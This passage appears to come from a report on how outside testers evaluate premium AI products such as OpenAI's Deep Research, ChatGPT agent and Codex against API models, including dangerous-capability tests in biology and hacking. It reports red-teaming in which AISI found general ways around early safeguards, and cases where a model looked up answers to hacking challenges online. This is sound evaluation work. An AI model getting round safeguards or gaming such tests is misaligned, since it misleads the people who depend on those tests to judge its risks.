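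Even for the attempts without feedback, the scoring was more generous than ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right, even if the model then replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so testers may be able to build a usable selector.

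Larger token budgets helped less on *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex three times on each task and combined the results. Building a consensus changed the average score by −0.2 points and majority voting changed it by +0.5, though both used three times as many tokens. Choosing the best run added 4.5 points, but this required the answer key. Higher reasoning effort did not help either. It used 12% more tokens and changed the score by −1.0 points, which was within the range of chance.

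Voting has limits even with many attempts. METR (2026) cites a 2024 study, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which the usual ways of choosing an answer without an automatic check stopped improving after several hundred samples.

AISI's feedback is fairly realistic for programming and cybersecurity, where users can check results themselves. For a doctor with an unusual case, or someone trying to design a biological weapon, the study's results with feedback probably overstate how much extra tokens would help.

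### Why this is not yet a match for Deep Think or Pro

McFadyen and colleagues ran no premium tier, so the evidence that testers can match one comes from elsewhere. When Epoch AI raised GPT-5's token budget tenfold, to 1 million, the model equalled Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. The AISI study treats 1 million tokens as the usual budget and finds further gains above it, mostly for models newer than GPT-5. These results make it more likely that testers can match older premium products in mathematics. They are less informative about current products, because the premium tiers have also improved.

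Comparing the scores doesn't settle this question. An average of 62.5% on 12 public FrontierMath problems can't be compared with Deep Think's 29% on 290 mostly secret ones, and newer models may have seen the public problems in training. The researchers used only 100 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and removed the multiple-choice questions from the last. They warn against comparing their scores with published results. A direct test would run GPT-5.4 with 10 million tokens and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same problems, with the same tools and one final answer each.

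Larger token budgets are also a poor substitute for more computation in training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published results for many models and found that those trained with more computation scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of models needed 111,300 tokens, while a group trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) In every period he examined, the gains from extra tokens eventually flattened.

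His comparison averages the ten best models in each group, and these differ in age and design as well as in training computation, so it is not a controlled experiment. But it is consistent with Gemini 3 Deep Think's improvement on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, most of which came from a new underlying model. If a product uses weights that testers can't call, they may have to spend many times as much to match it with an older model, and for hard tasks there may be no budget large enough.

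### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Testers could pay for fewer long runs if they could predict high-budget results from cheap ones. Brown wants developers to make such projections, and Cerruti, in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, argues that safety claims should specify how much attacker effort they cover. AISI is working on forecasting methods but still lists their reliability as an open question.

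The simplest way to project a score is to assume that every doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points. AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each, so the projection for 100 million tokens would be about 35%. But a tester does not know at what budget the gain per doubling will change. On HealthBench, scores had flattened before 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, the rate of complete attacks stayed at zero until at least 30 million tokens, so a projection from smaller budgets would have been far too low. Counting completed steps would have shown progress earlier.

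Testers can measure scores at different token budgets by recording the score at each point in one long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did, or by starting a separate run for each budget. METR warns that the results may differ, because an agent that knows it has a week may plan differently from one that knows it has a day. If the models would have worked faster with a known limit of 1 million tokens, the study understates their scores at that budget and overstates the gain from a larger one. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

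*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the most direct test of forecasting so far, gave forecasters the first 5–20% of a single run by an AI research agent and asked how the agent's best score would develop. Simply assuming that the score would not change was at least as accurate as the forecasts of GPT-5.6 Sol and a specialised forecasting model on all 47 tasks, and as those of Claude Opus 5 on 46. An agent's best score tends to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and the language models predicted gains that did not occur.

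Forecasts improved when the forecaster saw several runs of each task together. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for ranking tasks by room for improvement rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. When the model saw only a task description, its error was four to five times as large. These were research tasks, so the method might work differently on safety tests. A tester could not use it to learn what a model can do with 100 million tokens, but could make several short runs of every task and use the rest of the budget on the tasks that seem most likely to improve.

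## Deep Research, first offered only inside ChatGPT

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research in ChatGPT, using an early version of the unreleased o3 that it had trained further to browse the web. For months, no API model had the same weights, so outside testers could not reproduce the product exactly with any scaffold or token budget. OpenAI's own tests showed a large lead over o1 in hacking and programming and a smaller one in biology. Most outsiders could only check the product by asking it questions in ChatGPT, so academics collected its reports from the website and compared them with what API models wrote when given search tools.

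### A model trained for one product

Deep Research spends 5 to 30 minutes on a question and returns a report with citations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). It plans a series of searches, reads web pages and any files the user uploads, and runs Python to analyse data or draw graphs. If a search finds nothing useful, it can go back and try a different approach.

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained the model with reinforcement learning on new sets of browsing tasks. Some tasks had one right answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric. Another model graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric.

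OpenAI's launch figures don't show how much of Deep Research's improvement came from its tools and how much from its training. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.1% for o1, but only Deep Research had browsing and Python. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that often require web browsing, it scored 67.4% with one attempt per question and 72.6% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts. The previous best was 63.6%. Subscribers could hardly have repeated the 64-attempt test, since each question would have used almost two thirds of their monthly allowance.

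### Launch, system card and API

OpenAI opened Deep Research to ChatGPT Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025, with up to 100 queries a month. The next day it added a note to the launch post saying that it had tested the early o3 for dangerous capabilities, rated it Medium risk, and would publish a system card when it opened the product to the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card and opened Deep Research to Plus subscribers on 25 February, so Pro subscribers had been using the product for 23 days before the detailed test results came out.

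OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to release a model rated Medium, so earlier publication would not have stopped the launch. But outside researchers would have wanted to know two things in the card. Deep Research was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium in cybersecurity, and OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

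OpenAI has not given a clear reason for keeping the model out of the API. A white paper on the model at first seemed to link the decision to the company's research on persuasion. According to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI said that the paper was worded incorrectly, that the two matters were separate, and that it had corrected the text. In the current system card, OpenAI says it is reconsidering how it assesses real-world persuasion, but does not mention API access.

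Readers might have connected the API delay with concerns about mass persuasion because of an argument in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI argues there that Deep Research is a poor tool for mass persuasion because it is slow, uses a lot of computation and has low rate limits. Those limits came from the ChatGPT plans, and an API would probably have loosened them. The computation required is another possible reason for the delay. OpenAI called the product "very compute intensive" when it explained who would get access first, but it did not say that this was why developers had to wait.

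OpenAI released the Deep Research models to developers in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that these were the versions of o3 and o4-mini that Deep Research already used in ChatGPT. The same announcement added web search to o3-pro, which came out in June 2025, so API-based testers had waited at least about four months. By then they could also call the ordinary o3.

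### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI tested the version that subscribers received and a research version without the added safety training. It ran many of the tests both with and without browsing. The scores below are for the subscribers' version, except on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, where OpenAI does not specify the version.

| Test | With browsing | Without browsing | o1 |
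|---|---|---|---|
| University-level hacking challenges, pass@12 | 91% | 55% | Little more than a third of the score without browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges, pass@12 | 70% | 47% | Significantly lower |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 28% | 27% | Lower |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 72% | 68% | Slightly lower |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 68% | 68% | About 48% |

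The hacking challenges are weak evidence that browsing made the model much more dangerous, because the model often found answers online. Each challenge asks the solver to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges, many with published solutions. When it read the model's attempts, it found that the model had often looked up the crucial steps or the hidden text itself.

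After OpenAI removed those attempts, the single-attempt success rate with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% on the university-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional ones. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the results without browsing. The scores without browsing are therefore the better guide to what the model could do against a new target.

Even those scores were nearly three times o1's on the university-level challenges. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI took o1's score from an earlier card and had since repaired some faulty challenges. But it repaired less than 10% of the set, which is probably too little to explain the difference.

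Deep Research's lead in biology was smaller. It scored 4 points higher than o1 on the multiple-choice questions, and it was still well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where the median expert scored 42%. Specialists who tried the research version found it meaningfully better than o1 at thinking up new biological threats, because it could connect knowledge from separate sources. However, none of its 31 designs reached the level that OpenAI calls high risk, and the specialists considered none of its answers both new and technically feasible.

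Testing the app would have revealed less about these dangers. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the research version scored 62% with browsing and the subscribers' version 55%. The difference was much larger on written questions about creating a biological threat. The research version scored above 20% on every stage, while the subscribers' version refused to answer about the physical steps and scored zero on them. An outsider with a ChatGPT account could have confirmed that the refusals worked, but could not have measured what the model was able to do without them.

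Part of Deep Research's lead over o1 in the autonomy tests, which cover programming and AI research, may come from the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran o1 with one scaffold and its newer models with another. A test in which models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's employees provides stronger evidence of a lead. The code is not on the internet, and OpenAI turned browsing off. Deep Research scored 30 points higher than o1, and OpenAI estimates that later corrections to the grading would have raised the older models' scores by only 1 to 5 points.

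OpenAI rated the model Medium for autonomy instead of High because it still did badly on realistic machine learning research. For instance, it reached at least a bronze-medal result in only 11% of 75 data science competitions.

Deep Research stood out in every area except persuasion. Human raters found its arguments more convincing than 80–90% of those written by people on a debating forum, but earlier models did about as well. In a game where one model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, Deep Research won 24% of the time, while the smaller o3-mini won 62%.

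OpenAI says that all these results "should still be seen as a lower bound". Better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more ability. In some tests, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools to get better results, but only for the research version without browsing.

A tester who gave o1 a browser in February 2025 would probably not have matched Deep Research's scores. Browsing added at most 4 points to those scores on the biology and programming tests in the table, so most of the lead over o1 must have come from the model. OpenAI did not publish comparable results for o1 with the same browser or for the early o3 before its browsing training, so readers can't tell how much of the lead came from that training and how much came from o3 being a better model than o1.

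### Comparing reports from the app with an API model

None of these tests measured whether Deep Research wrote good reports, which is what people paid for. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this in July 2025 with 100 requests for literature reviews. The researchers, who work at ByteDance, started from published survey articles. For each article, they had a language model write a request that the article would answer perfectly, including a cutoff date for sources. They could then compare a system's references with those experts had chosen for the article.

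They collected the reports by hand from the ChatGPT and Gemini websites between 14 and 25 July, much as Epoch AI's staff did soon afterwards when testing Deep Think on mathematics. For comparison, they ran ordinary models by script with Google search and a tool for reading web pages. Language models then checked whether each cited source supported the statement citing it, and whether uncited statements were true.

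| System | Cited statements per report | Supported by the source | Uncited statements judged true | References shared with the expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.9% | 95.8% | 38.5% |
| o3 with search | 16.2 | 31.4% | 82.2% | 29.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.9% | 92.2% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 6.6 | 59.2% | 96.1% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 14.9 | 73.7% | 92.6% | 33.7% |

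A typical report from OpenAI's Deep Research contained about 70 cited statements that the sources supported, compared with about five for o3 with search. These figures come from multiplying the number of cited statements by the share that the sources supported. A tester who had used o3 with search as a stand-in for Deep Research would have badly underestimated it.

However, Li and colleagues allowed the ordinary models only five tool calls per request, because more text would not fit in the models' context. This limit is very low for a literature review and probably explains much of the difference in length. It doesn't explain why so many of o3's citations were wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4 had the same limit and its citations were almost as reliable as Deep Research's. A tester could therefore come close to Deep Research's citation reliability with a simple scaffold and a different API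 model, although Claude Sonnet 4's reports were much shorter.

Gemini Deep Research had a less consistent advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote far more and cited more accurately, but a smaller share of its references matched the experts' choices, and a slightly smaller share of its uncited statements were true.

The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added a separate writing module to o3. OpenAI's description of the training suggests more simply that the model had practised writing reports and received grades for them. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it only examines the finished text.

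### A stronger API model in an open scaffold

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave API models a better chance by testing research products alongside an open-source research scaffold from the software company LangChain, which anyone can run with an API model. The systems wrote articles on the subjects of 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's review for "Good Article" status. The researchers collected the AI-written articles between 15 and 19 December 2025.

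Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each new article against the Wikipedia version on 39 points of style, neutrality and breadth, and the writing score reflects how often the new article won. The researchers also measured how many of Wikipedia's facts each new article contained and how many of its cited statements the source supported.

| System | Writing score | Wikipedia facts covered | Cited statements supported |
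|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 20.7 | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| LangChain scaffold with GPT-5 | 53.6 | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research with o3 | 31.1 | 25.1% | 57.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3 Pro | 58.3 | 28.8% | 67.0% |

Here the scaffold with GPT-5 wrote better articles than OpenAI's own product and cited sources more accurately, though it covered slightly fewer facts. This result does not contradict ReportBench, since GPT-5 is newer than o3. It suggests that a product built on special weights can lose its lead once a better general model reaches the API. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the same scaffold raised the writing score by 33 points.

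Google's newest product still beat the scaffold in writing and in coverage of facts. Its lead in writing was under 5 points, and the judge was a Gemini model, which may have favoured another Gemini model's style. Its lead of almost 8 points in coverage is more persuasive, because coverage is scored against a list of facts. Wang and colleagues also used a Gemini model to check the facts, but that task leaves less room for preference.

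### What testers could not control in the app

Neither comparison used the same amount of work on both sides. OpenAI's launch post has a chart showing that Deep Research passes more tasks as it makes more tool calls. OpenAI could set the number of tool calls in its own tests, but an ordinary ChatGPT user could not. When a product beats an API model, the cause may therefore be better training or more searching.

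It is also hard for testers to control which version they use. From April 2025, ChatGPT moved subscribers to a lighter version based on o4-mini once they had used up their queries for the standard version, which used o3. Li and colleagues made sure they used the standard version, but a less careful tester could have mixed the two. A developer can also change a product without renaming it. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven research products through their own interfaces and later repeated part of the work with newer ones. The best of the newer products found 25.1% of the papers that experts had cited, compared with 20.9% for OpenAI's, the best of the original seven. The newer products found more mainly by listing more papers, so a smaller share of the papers they listed was relevant.

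Usage caps discourage repeated runs, without which testers can't tell a real difference from luck. Under the Pro plan's limit in early 2025, three sets of 100 reports would have taken three months or three subscriptions. Zhang and colleagues did run their tests three times, and the standard deviation of the share of expert-cited papers found was at most about 3 percentage points. OpenAI led second-place Gemini by 5.7 points, so the lead is probably real, though it doesn't exceed the variation between runs by a wide margin.

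Testers also could not control which websites the product read. OpenAI blocked several sites before it ran GAIA because the answers had leaked online. Li and colleagues could only give the products instructions. Some products ignored the cut-off date and went straight to the survey article behind the request, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite it. In TaxoBench, the products retrieved the source survey in 119 of 504 runs. The survey is not one of the papers the products had to find, but a product that has read it can copy its references.

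Scores also depend heavily on the request. OpenAI's product found 20.9% of the experts' papers in TaxoBench but only 3.3% of the experts' references in ReportBench. ReportBench required a written review instead of a classification of papers, and its reference lists averaged 153 entries, compared with about 53 papers in TaxoBench. Such scores are useful for comparing systems within one test, but they are a poor estimate of how much of the literature a subscriber's report will miss.

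### How closely the API matches ChatGPT

API access solves some of these problems. An OpenAI employee posting as nikunj told developers in *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* that they were getting "the same deep research models available in ChatGPT". Testers can now use a script to specify the model, repeat a question and record every search. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, also describes a setting that limits the number of tool calls, so testers can compare the model with others more fairly.

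Before the research begins, ChatGPT uses another model to ask the user follow-up questions, then has a model rewrite the request in more detail. The API leaves out both steps, so a short question may produce a worse report through the API than in the app, even though the research model is the same. Testers can add similar steps, but they have to write their own prompts.

In July 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT subscribers a version of Deep Research with a visual browser as part of ChatGPT agent, the successor product. Since February 2026, subscribers have been able to connect Deep Research to any app, restrict its searches to sites they trust, and interrupt it while it works. In the API, the model can search the web and files, run code, and use outside data sources that offer a simple search-and-fetch interface.

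Testing through the API gives testers more control and saves labour, but it can cost far more than testing by hand. The o3 version costs $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, five times the price of ordinary o3. One developer who replied to nikunj reported using about a million tokens of each kind per question, which comes to $50. At that rate, 100 reports would cost $5,000, while a $200 subscription originally covered 100. The developer was asking about mathematical conjectures, and simpler questions may cost much less.

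OpenAI recommends running long requests in the background, but this mode stores responses for about ten minutes and does not meet OpenAI's terms for retaining no data. Testers who need to keep their questions secret can avoid this mode by keeping the connection open until the report is ready. The model may still put parts of a secret question into its web searches unless testers turn web search off and supply the documents themselves.

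Testers also cannot use the API to repeat OpenAI's hacking tests on the same model. In those tests, the model typed commands on a Linux machine with hacking software installed. Developers cannot connect tools of that kind to the Deep Research models, and OpenAI directs anyone who needs them to ordinary o3. Outsiders can now measure how well the product does research, but for the result behind its first Medium rating in cybersecurity, they must still rely on OpenAI's card or test a related model.

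## ChatGPT agent and tests that depend on its developer

OpenAI eventually made the Deep Research models available through its API. There is no sign that it did the same for ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, so outsiders needed OpenAI's help to measure it on a large scale. OpenAI invited biologists, security researchers and two government institutes to test the agent. It also ran the agent on FrontierMath itself and had Epoch AI grade the answers. On most tests of dangerous abilities, the agent did about as well as o3, the closest standard API model, though it seemed to do better on work that required searching many sources.

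### What the agent combined

Part of ChatGPT agent came from Operator, a product that used websites by looking at screenshots and then clicking, typing and scrolling. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the first version, from January 2025, as a combination of GPT-4o's vision and further reinforcement learning. That May, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing this version with one based on o3 but keeping the API version on GPT-4o. Only Pro subscribers could use the new version, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3*. OpenAI offered the older API model only to developers it had selected, according to a reply in the forum thread *How can I access the Computer use preview model?* Anyone who tested Operator through the API that summer was therefore testing a model that the product itself no longer used.

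ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser control with Deep Research's searching and report writing. It also had a terminal for running commands and code, and access to apps such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), one new model from the o3 family used all these tools. The tools shared a virtual computer, so the model could download a file in the browser, change it in the terminal and check the result in the browser.

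OpenAI opened ChatGPT agent on 17 July to its Pro, Plus and Team plans, which cost $200, $20 and $30 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent*. Testers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI's help page lists web, phone and desktop apps for the agent but no API version. In August developers could call GPT-5's reasoning model, but OpenAI describes that model as the successor to o3, and it came without the agent's browser and virtual computer.

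OpenAI has since replaced the agent with ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, any developer can now run agents on a scaffold that OpenAI maintains, so a similar product would probably be easier to test today.

### A High rating without a large jump

OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It reasoned that its earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together cross it even if each looked minor on its own. The biology results fit that description:

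| Test | Result | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Agent and o3 both above 20% at every stage when they could browse | No comparison |
| 350 questions about virology experiments | Agent no higher than earlier models | All models above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Agent highest | All models below the median expert's 42% |
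| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | All models between 63% and 80% | Better than about 80% of experts, no better than their consensus |

OpenAI found almost no difference between the agent and o3 in hacking. It had switched to a harder set of challenges and ran o3 on the new set too, so this comparison is fairer than the one it had published between Deep Research and o1. With 12 attempts at each challenge and no browsing, the agent did slightly better than o3 on university-level challenges and slightly worse on school-level and professional-level ones. Neither model could complete two simulated network attacks unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. The models also scored about the same on AI research tasks.

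*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, argues from this similarity that OpenAI had never ruled out dangerous biological abilities in o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. If that is right, the new rating recognised an ability that developers could already buy through the API. The post also calls OpenAI's elicitation dubious and complains that readers can't tell which results would have worried the company. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for acting before it had proof. The two views are compatible, since the precaution could have been both sensible and late.

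### Tools or training

The clearest evidence about the effect of tools comes from tests in which o3 could also browse. On the written biology questions, both models then scored above 20% at every stage, so a tester could have matched most of the agent's performance there by giving o3 a search tool. On one set of short factual questions, o3 with browsing did slightly better than the agent, answering 95.4% correctly compared with 91.4%, though OpenAI found that the agent had sometimes lost points because it uncovered errors in the answer key.

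OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's score. It lowered that figure after further work to remove answers the model might have found online.

The agent had a larger lead in office work. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing real spreadsheets, OpenAI reports 23.3% for o3, 35.3% for the agent, and 45.5% for the agent when it could edit the files directly. Human testers scored 71.3%. Direct editing added 10 points with the same model, almost as much as the agent's initial 12-point lead over o3. OpenAI does not say exactly which tools o3 had, so training may explain only part of that lead.

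Training probably mattered more on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The agent scored 68.9%, 17.4 points above Deep Research, which already had a browser and special training in using it. But the agent also had a visual browser and a terminal, and OpenAI published no results for the agent without them.

### Testers whom OpenAI invited

Several of the outside tests used a "helpful-only" version of the agent, which was not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Neither a subscription nor an ordinary API account gives access to this version.

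The main groups were SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; FAR.AI, which does research on AI safety; the UK's AISI; and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI also invited seven individual experts in biosafety and biosecurity.

| Tester | Subject | Version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological abilities | Helpful-only, in ChatGPT | Eight staff, including two virologists who probed it for about 10 hours |
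| Seven experts | Biological abilities | Helpful-only | 3–5 hours each |
| FAR.AI | Biological safeguards | Not specified | 40 hours over two weeks |
| UK AISI | Biological safeguards | Prototypes, some with protections removed | From May 2025 into August |
| CAISI | Security of the product | Early access, then the released product | July 2025 |

SecureBio typed questions into ChatGPT agent's chat window and could ask only a few. From its virology test, it chose 15 questions that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that o3 got right. The agent did no better than o3 on either group. On ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

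That second result is only suggestive. A model with a 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. Still, the result fits the impression of SecureBio's staff that the agent was about as good as o3 except on tasks where combining many sources helps, where it had some new abilities that could help an attacker.

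The product also changed while SecureBio was testing it. During two other tests, the agent suddenly stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's.

The seven experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. It came close to a specialist on knowledge questions but did worse when it had to use tools, perhaps because of technical glitches. They thought it would most help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work and thousands of dollars.

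OpenAI separately had people without a biology background answer written quizzes with and without the agent, whose safeguards were on this time. Average scores on one quiz were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but it could have missed a modest benefit.

AISI had the deepest access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings in which AISI reported weaknesses, after which OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and AISI tried again. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and test without risking an account ban. It found several general ways around early safeguards, which OpenAI patched, and it judged the final system substantially stronger. FAR.AI found partial weaknesses but considered the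 agent more resistant to biological misuse than other models it had tested in a comparable way. CAISI found two security flaws in the product, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

These tests improved the product, but they give little information about how much more it could do than o3, because AISI and CAISI were checking its defences. Outsiders also learned about the tests mainly from OpenAI. NIST (2025), the American agency that houses CAISI, refers readers of its own notice to the companies' blog posts for the results. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* makes the broader complaint that the public is relying on "the good graces of AI companies" to apply safeguards.

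### Sixteen runs by OpenAI, graded by Epoch AI

For FrontierMath, OpenAI ran the agent 16 times on each of the 290 secret problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI graded the answers, and the average score was 27.4%.

Epoch AI could hardly have done the same work in the app. Sixteen runs of 290 problems make 4,640 attempts, which would have taken almost 12 months on one Pro subscription at 400 requests a month. Twelve subscriptions would have been enough to finish in one month for $2,400, but staff would have had to enter about 13 times as many problems as they did for Deep Think.

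OpenAI's claim that the agent beat o3 by a wide margin is based on an uneven comparison. OpenAI chose the agent's settings, allowed it 128,000 tokens per answer, and gave it a browser and a terminal. Epoch AI had run o3 with 100,000 tokens and only Python. When GPT-5 came out the next month, it scored 25% on Epoch AI's scaffold with that smaller budget and no web search, so the standard API model nearly matched the agent.

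Epoch AI later compared the agent's 16 runs with 32 of its own runs of GPT-5 with a larger token budget. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at least once:

| Attempts per problem | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 34% | 35% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% |
| 8 | 45% | 43% |
| 16 | 49% | 45% |
| 32 | No data | 46% |

The agent was slightly behind on a single attempt but gained more from repeated attempts. Across its 16 runs, it solved 142 problems, including 14 that no other model solved in the 111 other runs Epoch AI had collected. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model did, in 32 runs.

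Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely reason, because some problems require adapting obscure results. It describes the agent as the only model in the collection with a search tool, but Deep Think had one too, which may explain the two problems that only Deep Think solved. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had access to 237 of the 290 problems. This does not seem to have helped earlier OpenAI models, but Epoch AI does not report how many of the 14 problems were among the 53 that OpenAI did not have.

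All the models together had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Each doubling of attempts added about one percentage point less than the previous one, and Epoch AI used this trend to estimate how many more problems repeated attempts could solve. It added 6 percentage points for the agent, 1 for GPT-5 and 6 for all the other models, which puts the ceiling at about 70%. This estimate depends on a simple extrapolation and on a version of the benchmark that turned out to contain many more errors than Epoch AI had assumed.

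Epoch AI checked part of the estimate for GPT-5 by giving it 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved. Every attempt failed. Epoch AI could not extend ChatGPT agent's runs in the same way because it had no API for the agent.

Independent grading prevented OpenAI from marking its own answers generously. But Epoch AI did not choose the prompt or the tools, and it could not tell from the answers alone whether subscribers got the same configuration. For Deep Think, by contrast, Epoch AI's staff had used the paid product themselves. The 27.4% result is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI could get from the agent, but somewhat weaker evidence of what a subscriber could get.

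### Comparing one developer with another

Neither arrangement produced a ranking of agents from different companies. OpenAI ran FrontierMath only on its own agent. SecureBio chose many of its questions based on what o3 could answer, so its results cannot be compared with scores for Claude or Gemini.

Testing by invitation can support broader comparisons if the developer provides a model that testers can run through full benchmarks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a likely launch version and a helpful-only version of it. SecureBio published all the benchmark scores and its methods on its own website, which is a clear improvement on a summary in OpenAI's card.

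Refusals still make it hard to compare models. In another pre-release test, SecureBio ran four biology benchmarks and compared the results with those of other developers' models. On two of the benchmarks, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than the tested model after a correction for refusals, but both had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Their corrected scores cover only the questions they answered, which may have been easier than the rest. For a proper comparison, SecureBio would need a helpful-only version of each model, which only its developer can supply.

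## Codex and Claude Code against testers' own scaffolds

Outsiders need much less help from OpenAI to test Codex, its programming product, than they did to test ChatGPT agent, because Codex's command-line scaffold is open source and OpenAI has usually added the models it trains for Codex to the API within a few weeks. METR can also run Claude Code, Anthropic's competing product, by script. In February 2026 it compared both products' scaffolds with its own and found no significant difference. Two other analyses, mostly of scaffolds that are not commercial products, found that the choice of scaffold could change a model's score by up to 28 percentage points or its cost by a factor of about 100.

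### Three things called Codex

OpenAI uses the name Codex for a product, a scaffold and a series of models. ChatGPT subscribers use the product to write, change and review code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), they can use it in a terminal, a code editor, a browser or the ChatGPT phone app, and can move a job between their own computer and OpenAI's cloud.

The scaffold is Codex CLI, a command-line program that OpenAI released in April 2025. Testers can read its code, change it and run it on their own tasks, but they cannot inspect the cloud service in the same way.

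One of the models, GPT-5-Codex, was a version of GPT-5 trained further on engineering work such as building projects, fixing bugs and reviewing code. When OpenAI employees used it, it generated 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the 10% of requests that needed the least text, and spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing on the 10% that needed the most. OpenAI recommended it only for programming in Codex or similar environments.

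A tester can run ordinary GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold, or a Codex model in a different scaffold, but neither result is a score for the Codex product.

### Coding models that subscribers got first

At least four Codex models reached subscribers before the API:

| Model | In Codex | In the API | Delay | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | 8 days | None |
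| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | By 4 December 2025 | At most 15 days | None |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 2 to 6 weeks | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days | Working to enable access "safely" |

The two API dates in 2026 come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's notice about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is undated, but GitHub (2025) was letting programmers connect to the model with their own API keys on 4 December. Neowin's *OpenAI's most advanced coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is now available via API* dates the model's announcement to the month before its API release.

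OpenAI wrote only that it planned to offer GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through the API soon. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), it called that model its most capable cybersecurity model so far but placed it below the High risk level, and did not connect the API delay with that risk.

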